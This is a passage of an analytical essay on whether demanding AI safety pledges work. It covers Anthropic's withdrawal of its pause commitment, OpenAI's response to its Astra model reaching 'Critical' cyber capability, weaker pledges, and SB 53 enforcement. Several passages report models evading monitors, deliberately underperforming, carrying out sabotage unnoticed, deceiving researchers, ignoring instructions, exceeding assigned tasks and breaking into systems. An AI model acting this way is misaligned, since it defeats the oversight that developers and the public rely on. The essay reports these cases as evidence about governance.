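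Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, considers the Hubinger exchange a poor example and says the early versions were full of ambiguities about what a commitment meant. But he concedes, in comments that Mowshowitz quotes, that much of the 2023 text and many employees' statements presented the commitments as far more binding than they proved to be. He calls this poor judgement and counts himself among those at fault. Because he prefers the new policy to the old one, his concession is stronger evidence than the same point from a critic.

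Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic broke important promises that people had relied on, and that it was right to admit this early, which was more honest than quietly rewriting the policy just before a release. He adds that almost nobody, even among the critics, thinks Anthropic should carry out a senseless pause just because it once said it would. Habryka, who wants Anthropic to stop scaling for other reasons, calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and agrees that dropping it was right. Both think a company can be right to abandon a promise and should still answer to people for having made it.

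Much of the disagreement comes from people using "breach" to mean different things. If it means acting against the text in force, the rewrite was probably not a breach, because Anthropic had reserved the right to amend the policy and its board approved the change. The company also doesn't seem to have been escaping an immediate pause. Two weeks earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, though it admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. If the model had been able to do so, the old policy would have required a written case about the risk of harmful aims, along with security measures that Anthropic already had.

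Anthropic committed a large breach if withdrawing a promise before it can bind counts as one. The amendment clause doesn't change this. By saying it expected most amendments to be incremental, Anthropic left room for a few bigger ones, but few readers would have expected it to remove the central promise. Still, Habryka goes slightly too far in treating a promise that its maker can revise as no commitment at all. People plan around laws that legislatures can repeal, because repeal takes time and effort, and Karnofsky says that changing the RSP was also slow and laborious. The pause commitment did restrain Anthropic somewhat, but far less than its wording suggested.

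The reason for the withdrawal also affects how much blame Anthropic deserves. Anthropic may well have been unable to achieve the security it had promised, but the 2023 policy called for a pause in that case. Anthropic was able to pause but decided that doing so would be unwise.

### GovAI's three options

Williams and Freund defend the rewrite by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused when it lacked the required safeguards, but it would then have fallen behind other developers and, in its own view, lost its ability to do safety research. It could have kept the commitment and later used the escape clause, but that would have given it an incentive to argue that its model added little to the existing risk, even if the model added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and introduce other measures. They prefer the third option because they think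 it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow.

They reached this view after a "rather negative" initial reaction, and they still see costs. A pause would have credibly shown that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have pushed others to act. A published report that calls the risk unacceptable while justifying a release would not have the same effect. They worry less about this than some critics do, partly because they never thought a pause was likely.

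Their objection to using the escape clause is weakened by a similar incentive that remains in the new policy. Anthropic may still justify going ahead by arguing that rivals create most of the risk, though its board and the Trust must then approve the decision. The incentive is probably smaller now, because finding otherwise would no longer oblige the company to stop. Karnofsky objects to waiting for a different reason. He expects that if Anthropic had invoked the clause, nobody would have been alarmed, and other developers would have learned that they could scrap such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

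The list of options is also incomplete. Anthropic could have kept a smaller promise to pause, perhaps for a fixed number of weeks while outsiders examined a model. Karnofsky concedes that it could also have published the new risk reports while keeping the old commitment, although he thinks the threat of a pause would have distorted the reports. Williams and Freund suggest further promises that Anthropic could have kept whatever its rivals did, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before it released models above a certain capability. So their argument shows that dropping the commitment openly was better than two alternatives, but not that Anthropic needed to give up so much.

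### Was the original promise a mistake?

By 2026 Anthropic was not going to pause alone, so it was more honest and better to remove the promise than to leave it in place for people to rely on. But that would be true whether the promise had been foolish from the start or had done two years of good before circumstances changed. To show that Anthropic should never have made the promise, a critic would also have to show that the company could have foreseen the outcome, or that the promise did too little good in the meantime.

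The evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic could have foreseen the outcome. It made the promise when prospects for strict regulation seemed near their best, and Sam Bowman, a researcher there, says the company misjudged how the environment would develop. Others expected the outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, says he never had the faintest confidence in the RSP. Changed circumstances also only partly excuse breaking this kind of promise. The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh objected, in a comment Mowshowitz quotes, that people want commitments precisely so that they can rely on them in unfavourable conditions.

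Thomas partly defends the 2023 policy as an experiment that taught companies they could not sensibly specify exact thresholds years in advance, and argues that it was better to learn this from a voluntary policy than from a law. Bowman similarly describes the rewrite as an attempt to work out which firm commitments have the most effect. Habryka replied that a company cannot find this out by making firm commitments, because a commitment that it is only trying out isn't firm. His reply shows that Anthropic should have told people the policy was an experiment, but not that the experiment was useless.

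Anthropic could have made a more candid promise when it published the RSP, by keeping the same demanding standards and saying prominently that it would pause only if its main rivals accepted similar ones. That same month, METR suggested wording that would let a developer continue if it judged the risk from others' progress unacceptable and had exhausted other ways to prevent that risk. Karnofsky now says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious design if he had foreseen how hard the RSP would be to revise. But he, Thomas and Habryka all fault Anthropic for letting people believe it would pause alone, and it could have corrected that belief without lowering its standards. A conditional promise would have won less trust in 2023, but Anthropic would have had less to take back in 2026.

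## Do demanding pledges change what companies do?

Anthropic never paused under its pause commitment, but the promise may still have changed how the company worked during the nearly two and a half years it was in force. One of OpenAI's models, however, has reached the level at which the company's framework called for a halt. Both cases, along with pledges that seem to have achieved little, offer some evidence about whether demanding promises lead companies to do more.

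### From a public target to work inside the company

A company creates a forcing function when it publishes a target it hasn't yet met. Staff, journalists and rivals can then compare what the company does with what it promised. Falling short would embarrass its leaders, so they put someone in charge of the target and let that person make demands on teams with other priorities. That person no longer has to persuade every engineer that the target matters, because the company has already said so in public.

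Karnofsky gives much the same account in the post he published alongside version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP. He stresses that the mechanism works as long as falling short would be embarrassing enough that the company works hard to avoid it, even if the promise isn't unbreakable. If he is right, a promise can do much of its good before a company drops it.

The early RSP also barred Anthropic from releasing a model that needed ASL-3 protections until those protections were in place. An unfinished safeguard would therefore delay a product, which gave even staff with little interest in safety a reason to help finish it. Version 3.0 relies much more on the pressure of embarrassment, because Anthropic no longer makes a general promise to delay a model when the company misses its safety goals.

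Either kind of pressure can fail. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether the company has met the target, or its leaders may not mind missing it. A target may also be too ambitious for staff to make a realistic plan to meet it. Karnofsky says roughly this happened with the RSP's highest levels.

### What the old RSP changed at Anthropic

Karnofsky's best example of success is resistance to *jailbreaks*, the tricks people use to get a model to give help it is supposed to refuse. The ASL-3 standard required strong resistance for a few dangerous subjects, mainly chemical and biological weapons. He believes Anthropic would not have reached the level of resistance it did without something very like the RSP. Its researchers developed Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen what users ask and what the main model answers. He says they prioritized this work largely because of pressure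 from the policy.

Once the filters had been invented, engineers had to build them into the systems that serve customers, keep them fast and inexpensive to run, and update them as those systems changed. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners selling access to the models ran the same filters. These people worked in different departments and disagreed about what was dangerous. The RSP gave them a common goal and gave one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a reason to meet regularly with all of them.

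The policy also seems to have made it harder to weaken the filters later. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it wrote a report explaining why it believed it had met the standard. Anthropic could still change the filters or grant exemptions, but Karnofsky says that when colleagues have since proposed doing so, others have often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

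He reports mixed results on security. The RSP prompted a company-wide effort and made Anthropic build up its security staff and systems faster, which he thinks was good. It also concentrated attention on protecting model weights and on a few particular measures, such as limiting how quickly data could leave the company's systems, which makes a file as large as a set of weights slower to steal. He is less sure that this was the best use of the effort, since broader protection against many lesser threats might have been worth more. Staff were also unsure whether ASL-3 security meant a standard that was achievable but not very ambitious, or an ambitious one that, in his view, was not reasonably achievable.

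The highest levels worked least well, because Karnofsky saw no way to provide the required protection against states in time without a pause or something close to it. He says the requirement made it harder to plan for the best protection the company could achieve and put pressure on its risk assessments.

Karnofsky concludes that the best target for a forcing function is "ambitious but achievable". He adds that it should be worth meeting under a wide range of circumstances, because a company can work very hard towards the wrong thing. Anthropic had based its old targets on what would keep risk low, without first asking whether it could meet them. For the roadmap that accompanies version 3.0, he and his colleagues asked who would have to do each piece of work and whether those people thought it was possible.

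Karnofsky is judging his own project. He helped invent these policies, has worked on Anthropic's full-time since January 2025, led its rewrite, and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. He credits the old policy with real achievements and considers it unworkable exactly where Anthropic has now abandoned it, which is convenient for the company. But some of what he says is awkward for him. He isn't sure the work on jailbreaks was worth the energy it took, and he admits that he had supported the targets that failed.

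The jailbreak example also doesn't show whether the risk of embarrassment or the risk of a delayed product motivated Anthropic, since it faced both. Karnofsky is fairly optimistic that the new roadmap will motivate staff without the threat of delay, but he calls this an open question, and colleagues have raised the same doubt. If the threat of delay was the main motivation, Anthropic has kept the targets but given up most of what motivated staff to meet them.

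### What OpenAI had promised to do at "Critical"

Under the version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that applied to Astra, a model reaches "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also reaches that level if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from start to finish.

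The framework requires much more at "Critical" than at "High", the level below. OpenAI may keep developing a model graded "High" for hacking, but it must have security controls, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. At "Critical", OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI must also "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards and security controls would meet a Critical standard.

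OpenAI hadn't specified the safeguards for that level when it published this version of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, so it had promised to stop if a model reached the level before it specified them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the new text, pointed out at the time that the safeguards were missing. According to the framework, OpenAI expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level.

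### Four weeks in August 2026

OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, and it said so publicly the next day. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced isolated testing environments, tighter limits on Astra's access to networks and tools, stronger protection for its weights, and monitoring whenever it acted as an agent. The company paused the work on Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework, and suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of hacking risk.

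By 18 August the two-week pause in reinforcement learning was over, but the largest planned run and a significant amount of Astra work were still on hold. OpenAI was moving that work to more secure systems, starting with safety research. Under the new monitoring rules, staff who receive a top-priority alert have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI said meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

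The company restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later it confirmed that Astra was "Critical" and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got access first, with paying customers to follow within days, and that only a small group of trusted testers could use the model's most powerful hacking abilities.

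| What the framework said | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls for "Critical" | Announced stricter controls within a day of its finding and paused only the Astra work that did not meet them |
| Have sufficient safeguards during development | Added isolation, encryption and monitoring, and kept some Astra work paused until it complied |
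| Have sufficient safeguards before release | Judged them sufficient on 1 September and released the model two days later |
| OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches "Critical" | Announced a rewrite on 18 August, after finding that Astra might already be there |

How far OpenAI kept its promise depends mostly on how one reads the first row. The framework calls for a halt only until OpenAI has *specified* the safeguards. The company could say that it did this almost at once, or even that the halt was never required, because it didn't confirm the grade until 1 September and had the safeguards by then. On that reading, it kept its promise. But someone who read the framework in 2025 would probably have expected development of a "Critical" model to stop while OpenAI drew up a general standard. Instead, OpenAI wrote its requirements under pressure over several weeks, while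 some training of Astra continued.

It did more to satisfy the second and third rows, though OpenAI decided what counted as sufficient. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide, with oversight from a board committee. Some of the published results are encouraging. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in hacking-related jailbreak tests, against 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests based on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol, without its usual safeguards, targeted the surrounding security systems 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did.

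Other results are less reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI relied on monitoring as one of its main safeguards. Six days after the release, it revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. This does not prove that the safeguards were inadequate, but an outside judge might have wanted more time. A complaint under SB 53 has since challenged what OpenAI published about the risks.

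To lower its safeguards under the framework's escape clause about rivals, OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, show that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and still protect its model better than the rival does. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its announcements about Astra. So it weakened the promise, mainly by reading "halt" narrowly, but did not set it aside.

### How much of this was due to Hugging Face?

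The break-in at Hugging Face would have given any developer a reason to slow down. Fortune (2026) reports that it involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Astra was not involved. So OpenAI faced two separate problems within a few weeks, and only one arose from a threshold in its framework.

Judging by OpenAI's own statements, the best-known part of its slowdown would probably have happened without the framework. Right after the incident, the company stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later attributed the two-week training pause to the incident as well, although on 18 August it had given both the incident and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down. In the week of the Astra announcement, staff told the Black Hat security conference that OpenAI was already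 "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

The "Critical" finding explains other steps better. After 7 August, OpenAI extended required monitoring from training and evaluation to every use of Astra with tools. The system card separates the controls that followed the break-in from those that came with the finding. The latter included encrypting copies of the model, testing its alignment before staff could use it, and restricting its internal use for an initial period. Workloads that did not meet the requirements stayed paused. The hold on the largest run is harder to attribute to one event, because OpenAI linked it to new safety and security requirements that drew on both.

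OpenAI told reporters that the measures were more than a reaction to Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company would prefer to present them as planned, so its statement is weak evidence. A comparison with Anthropic is a little more informative. Anthropic had also found that its models had broken into real systems during tests, and it had dropped its pause commitment six months earlier. It did not follow OpenAI in pausing. Anthropic said its guardrails already prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The difference between the companies fits the view that a written threshold makes a company more likely to slow down, but it also fits the view that OpenAI had the worse problem, and two companies are too few to show which is right.

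My best reading of the dates would give the framework credit for a smaller effect than the headlines suggested.

Because of the pledge, OpenAI tested for a specific ability before release and publicly announced an uncertain result within a day. The pledge also set a higher standard for one model than the break-in alone seems to have prompted. These effects are useful but fall well short of a halt.

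Some of the changes have lasted, at least by OpenAI's own account. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said the company was still working on a framework to formalize this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, still lists isolated research environments and close monitoring of internal use among the company's safeguards.

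OpenAI also gave up a product. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had been due in October and was expected to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests it disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

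This decision is better evidence than the August pauses that OpenAI will bear a commercial cost for safety, because no outside emergency forced it to act that week. It is weaker evidence that the framework influenced the decision, because a model that deceives its makers and ignores instructions is also a bad product, and a company with no safety framework might have shelved it too. Still, the framework requires safeguards against misbehaviour by a model this capable, and withholding the model was one way to comply.

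### Two pledges that changed much less

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work on *superalignment*, the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over the next four years. This was a striking promise, because researchers at AI companies compete fiercely for computing power.

Less than a year later, in May 2024, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its other research groups.

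The wording made the promise hard to enforce. It didn't say how much computing power the team would get each year, so OpenAI could have provided very little at first and still claimed to be on course. Outsiders also didn't know how much computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. A company has little reason to fear embarrassment if nobody outside can measure a shortfall, and in this case the public learned of the problem mainly because people left. No product release depended on the pledge either, so OpenAI could release every model it wanted while the team waited for chips.

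The pledge may still have achieved something. Before the team broke up, it published research on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers. Some of this might not have happened if OpenAI had promised the team, say, 2 per cent of its computing power instead of 20. To find out, one would need to know how much computing power the team received and how much it would have received under the smaller promise. The reported shortfall from 20 per cent doesn't establish either amount.

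xAI's limit on lying, the 50 per cent threshold on the MASK test, had the opposite design, because it was precise enough for anyone to check. xAI nevertheless released a coding model that exceeded it, on the grounds that the limit didn't cover such models. Gallagher objects that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do, so the exemption removed the limit where it might have mattered most.

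The 50 per cent limit was more demanding than it sounds, because keeping to it would have meant giving up a finished product. It was clear and public and applied directly to a release, but xAI broke it anyway, apparently because it was willing to accept the criticism. Clear wording makes a breach visible, but someone at the company, or with power over it, still has to care whether the pledge is kept.

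The limit may have had some effect later. xAI then released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which Gallagher says scored 49 per cent, just under the limit. The company may have trained the model to be more honest to meet the limit, or the score may have been under the limit by chance. A result so close to the limit could also mean that xAI worked on improving the test score rather than honesty in general.

### Do companies with harder targets achieve more?

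AI offers only a handful of cases, but hundreds of companies have set targets for cutting carbon emissions, some more difficult than others. *The Effect of Target Difficulty on Target Completion* (Ioannou, Li and Serafeim, 2016) examined whether firms with more difficult targets completed a larger or smaller percentage of them. The data came from firms' reports to CDP, a nonprofit formerly called the Carbon Disclosure Project, which asks how large a cut they have promised, by when, and how much of it they have made.

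Ioannou and colleagues found that, on average, firms with harder targets completed a higher percentage of them, even though a harder target leaves more to do. If the difficulty of the target caused this, ambitious firms both made larger cuts and came closer to meeting their targets. Ambitious targets could lead to larger cuts even if firms completed a smaller percentage of them, since half of a 30 per cent cut is larger than four-fifths of a 10 per cent cut.

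The difficulty of the targets may not have been the cause, however, because firms choose their own. A firm that already plans to close a coal-fired plant can promise a large cut and be confident of making it. A firm with no cheap way to reduce emissions will promise less and may struggle to achieve even that. Managers who care about the climate may also set harder targets and work harder to meet them. Researchers can adjust for a firm's size, industry and past performance, but they can't see everything its managers knew when they chose the target. Downs and colleagues identified the same problem in treaties.

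The way firms report progress adds to the difficulty. A firm that measures its cut from an earlier year may have met part of its target before announcing it. Firms also supply their own figures, and one that quietly drops a target may stop reporting on it, which would make the targets still reported look more successful than the full set. A more convincing test would need an outside event that gave similar firms harder or easier targets regardless of their plans.

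Even if harder targets cause larger carbon cuts, the result may not carry over to AI safety. Half of a promised emissions cut is worth roughly half as much as the whole, because each tonne avoided helps about equally. Some safety work is similar, since a team with half the computing power it was promised can still do useful research. Protecting a model's weights is different because an attacker needs only one way in. A company that secures nine routes out of ten may still have very little protection against a determined state.

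## Do demanding pledges, and their abandonment, spread to rivals and into law?

A demanding pledge might do most of its good outside the company that makes it, if rivals copy it or legislators make it compulsory. When Anthropic published the RSP, it hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to have better safeguards, and hoped that similar policies would become industry standards or inform laws. If a pledge can spread this way, a company's decision to abandon it might spread too.

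### From one company's policy to three sets of rules

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's RSP, and the Seoul signatories then promised to write their own. Williams and Freund say that eleven companies besides Anthropic had one by early 2026, and that many of them used the RSP as a model.

Anthropic's example was one of several influences. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says he worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea, so some companies may have taken it up even if Anthropic had not gone first. After Seoul, they also had a promise to governments to keep. Anthropic probably sped up adoption by showing that a leading developer would accept such a policy and by giving others a text to adapt.

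SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the EU's Code of Practice now all call for these documents. Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the Code or in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Williams and Freund describe the companies' frameworks as a foundation for all three sets of rules. That is more plausible for the content of the Code than for the existence of the Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, before any company had a framework. Even with these rules, most risk management in the industry was voluntary in February 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

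### Did the demanding parts spread?

A company can copy the idea of a framework without copying its demanding parts. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on 65 criteria and calculated that a company matching the best score on every criterion would get 54 per cent, three times the median. Most developers had therefore not adopted stronger commitments that other companies had already published.

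The gap was widest in governance. Ten of the twelve companies got at least half marks for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. But eight scored zero on whether they have a senior executive responsible for risk, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. A company can write down a decision procedure without giving anyone new power to object to a release, which may be why procedures spread more easily.

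Companies outside the five leading developers got the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may face less pressure to do what they write, which would make ambitious documents easier to publish. The scores measure only what companies have published, and a company may do more or less than its framework says.

At least one demanding practice seems to have spread. Anthropic says that some other companies have introduced filters like those it built for ASL-3, which block help with biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Anthropic had activated its own protections in May of that year for much the same reason. The others may have acted mainly because their models reached the same level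 of capability at about the same time. Still, Anthropic had kept this part of its ambitious policy and had shown that a company could run such filters at a reasonable cost, whereas no company had shown that it could pause alone and remain competitive.

### What legislators took from the frameworks

Karnofsky had hoped that voluntary policies would serve as a minimum for regulation if politicians became serious about the risks. He thinks the most promising laws mostly require companies to have a policy resembling the RSP, and he does not think any law has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause under certain circumstances. The reason, he says, is that legislators find it much easier to require what companies already do, and care a great deal about whether a measure would slow the industry.

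A commenter on his post objected that the EU Code already contains something much like a duty to pause. Its Measure 4.2 lets a company develop, sell or use a model only if the company has determined that the model's systemic risks (large-scale risks to society) are acceptable. The commenter asked how this differed from the kind of regulation that would have stopped Anthropic from dropping its commitments.

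Under the Code, each company decides how much risk is acceptable. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample text for developers who want to follow the Code, sets out levels of risk and the safeguards each would require. In the section on hacking, for example, a model triggers the safeguards if it can solve, half the time, problems that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company would need security that could stop most attackers from stealing the model's weights. But METR notes that the Code doesn't prescribe these levels or safeguards, and that developers may choose others.

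The commenter is therefore right that European rules require companies to stop under certain conditions, and this requirement covers development as well as release. Karnofsky is also right that the rules don't specify demanding safeguards. A company with lax criteria could satisfy Measure 4.2 without ever having to stop, unless the European Commission challenged those criteria. The Commission gained powers to demand information and recall models only in August 2026.

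The Code could become more demanding over time, because it asks for a "state-of-the-art" framework, which it defines as one that goes beyond best practice. SB 53 similarly requires developers to describe how they incorporate the industry's agreed best practices. If one company adopts a stronger safeguard and shows that it works, regulators can ask why others have not. But if the leading companies all lower their standards, the same wording could weaken the rules, because regulators would find it harder to argue that best practice requires more.

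### The retreat by the leading companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. Reviewers said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

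The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies. The experts chose their own weights, and the institute averaged their grades. As Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes, the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several panel members share its concerns. The institute says it publishes the index to pressure companies through their reputations.

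These leanings matter more for the grades than for the finding about pauses, which anyone can check against successive versions of the frameworks. The survey's gaps also matter little for that finding, since the four companies that did not respond were Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The finding is clearest for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the institute urges both to reverse their retreat on pausing. Its main recommendations to OpenAI and Meta do not include this, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, two months before OpenAI slowed its work on Astra.

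Stelling and colleagues give more detail on two companies that revised their frameworks during the study. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. In the August version, it said only that it might give outside experts unredacted versions of its publications. It also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases to a statement that it "may" do so.

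The third version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, published in September 2025, made several thresholds vaguer. The second version had given AI progress at twice its 2020–2024 pace as an example of dangerous acceleration, while the third referred only to "historical rates". The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", which makes it harder for outsiders to know who is responsible. It added a provision that lets it justify releasing a model partly on the grounds that the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models.

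Google DeepMind improved the document in other ways. The Future of Life Institute credits it with extending its framework to manipulation, models that pursue aims of their own, and models used only inside the company. A company can cover more risks while promising less about each. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may also simplify its public text without changing what its staff do.

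OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Fortune reported that the company would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI also stopped testing models for persuasion and manipulation before release, and said it would deal with these risks through its terms of use and monitoring. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (ones adapted by further training), but was glad overall that it had updated the document. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Other experts praised the framework's clearer risk categories and its greater attention to models that might copy themselves or evade safeguards.

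### Did one company's retreat cause the others?

When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, though much of that weakening had already happened. Anthropic had a reputation for taking safety seriously, so a rival could argue that nobody should expect other companies to make promises that even Anthropic found unrealistic.

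| Date | Company | Change to its framework |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | May lower its safeguards if another developer is about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | May relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker safeguards |
| August 2025 | xAI | Drops its commitment to outside testing of safeguards |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | May count a model's small addition to rivals' risk in favour of release |
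| February 2026 | Anthropic | Removes its general promise to pause |

The February 2026 rewrite can't have caused changes that rivals made five to ten months earlier, but those rivals may have been imitating an older change. Anthropic widened its own escape clause six months before OpenAI added one, and Google DeepMind followed five months after OpenAI. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have found it easier to add such a clause once a competitor had done so. METR had suggested similar wording in 2023, though, so all three companies may have drawn on that.

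OpenAI's clause also does not seem to have started the change at Anthropic. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, two months before OpenAI published its revision. He may have found colleagues easier to persuade afterwards, but he already had his own reasons for wanting the rewrite.

Common pressures could explain the whole sequence without any imitation. All these companies were building more capable models, which brought them closer to needing expensive safeguards. They were competing for the same customers and researchers, and American politicians had become less interested in strict regulation. Laws such as SB 53, which were meant to make voluntary promises binding, may have added to the pressure, because a company that must follow its published framework has a reason to publish a less demanding one.

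A retreat can also spread through the frameworks' escape clauses. Suppose one developer releases a dangerous model without proper safeguards. A second then lowers its safeguards, as its framework permits. A third, which judges its models partly by how much risk they add to what already exists, then finds that its next model adds very little. Standards have fallen at all three, although the second and third have followed their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues warn of this kind of collective weakening. They also cite a counterargument from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

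A change in a rival's policy document is not enough to set off this chain, which starts with what the rival does. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards when it removed the pause commitment, so OpenAI could hardly have invoked its clause in response. Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if it can do so at similar cost. Such a clause could spread improvements just as the others spread retreats.

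Karnofsky hopes that other companies will adopt policies like version 3.0, including its regular risk reports and its roadmap of safety goals. He doesn't believe that any leading company would pause for long because of a policy like the old RSP, so he thinks little is lost if companies admit this. He also argues that abandoning the promise at the last moment would have sent rivals a much worse signal. That is a reasonable defence of the timing, but other companies could, as Williams and Freund fear, copy the part of the rewrite that frees them from a promise and ignore the new reporting duties.

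### Telling imitation from common pressure

Companies under little pressure to change would provide better evidence. If a developer whose models are nowhere near a dangerous threshold weakens its pause commitment soon after Anthropic does, imitation is the more likely cause. Common pressure is more likely if the companies closest to a threshold weaken theirs first, regardless of what their rivals have just announced. The ideal case would be a company that changed its policy for a reason its rivals did not share, such as a new chief executive. If those rivals changed their policies shortly afterwards, shared circumstances would be hard to blame.

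Internal documents would help even more. A draft written before a rival's announcement would be evidence against imitation, and Karnofsky's account of February 2025 is weak evidence of this kind. A memo citing the rival's decision as a precedent would be evidence for imitation. Researchers could also compare wording and check whether companies that drop a pause commitment also adopt risk reports like Anthropic's. The July index can't show whether the four companies copied one another or retreated under the same pressure, because the results would look much the same in either case.

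OpenAI's actions in August 2026 are some evidence against strong imitation. Six months after Anthropic dropped its promise, OpenAI still treated its own "Critical" threshold as a reason to slow down, even if it read the duty to halt narrowly. Its plan to rewrite the Preparedness Framework offers another test. If OpenAI removed the duty to halt and cited Anthropic's decision, the case for imitation would be stronger. If it instead cited the burden of the August slowdown, that would suggest it had reached the same conclusion from its own experience.

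## Does breaking a pledge bring penalties or public pressure?

A company deciding whether to abandon a demanding pledge will consider the penalties and public pressure that could follow. California's Attorney General can enforce SB 53, and prosecutors or campaigners can sue under older laws against misleading the public. Politicians and journalists can embarrass the company, and its own staff can report it. By December 2026, people had tried all of these, and OpenAI was facing a serious lawsuit. It would probably have avoided that lawsuit if its models hadn't broken into other organisations' computers.

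### What SB 53 enforces

SB 53 requires only developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires the framework to cover ten subjects, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities and how it protects unreleased weights. With each new model, the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments under the framework. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance.

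California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a fine of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. A campaign group that spots a violation can publicise it and complain, but cannot sue the company under this law.

Legislators gave up tougher provisions to reduce opposition, according to a September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and let companies send their assessments of internally used models to a state office confidentially instead of publishing them.

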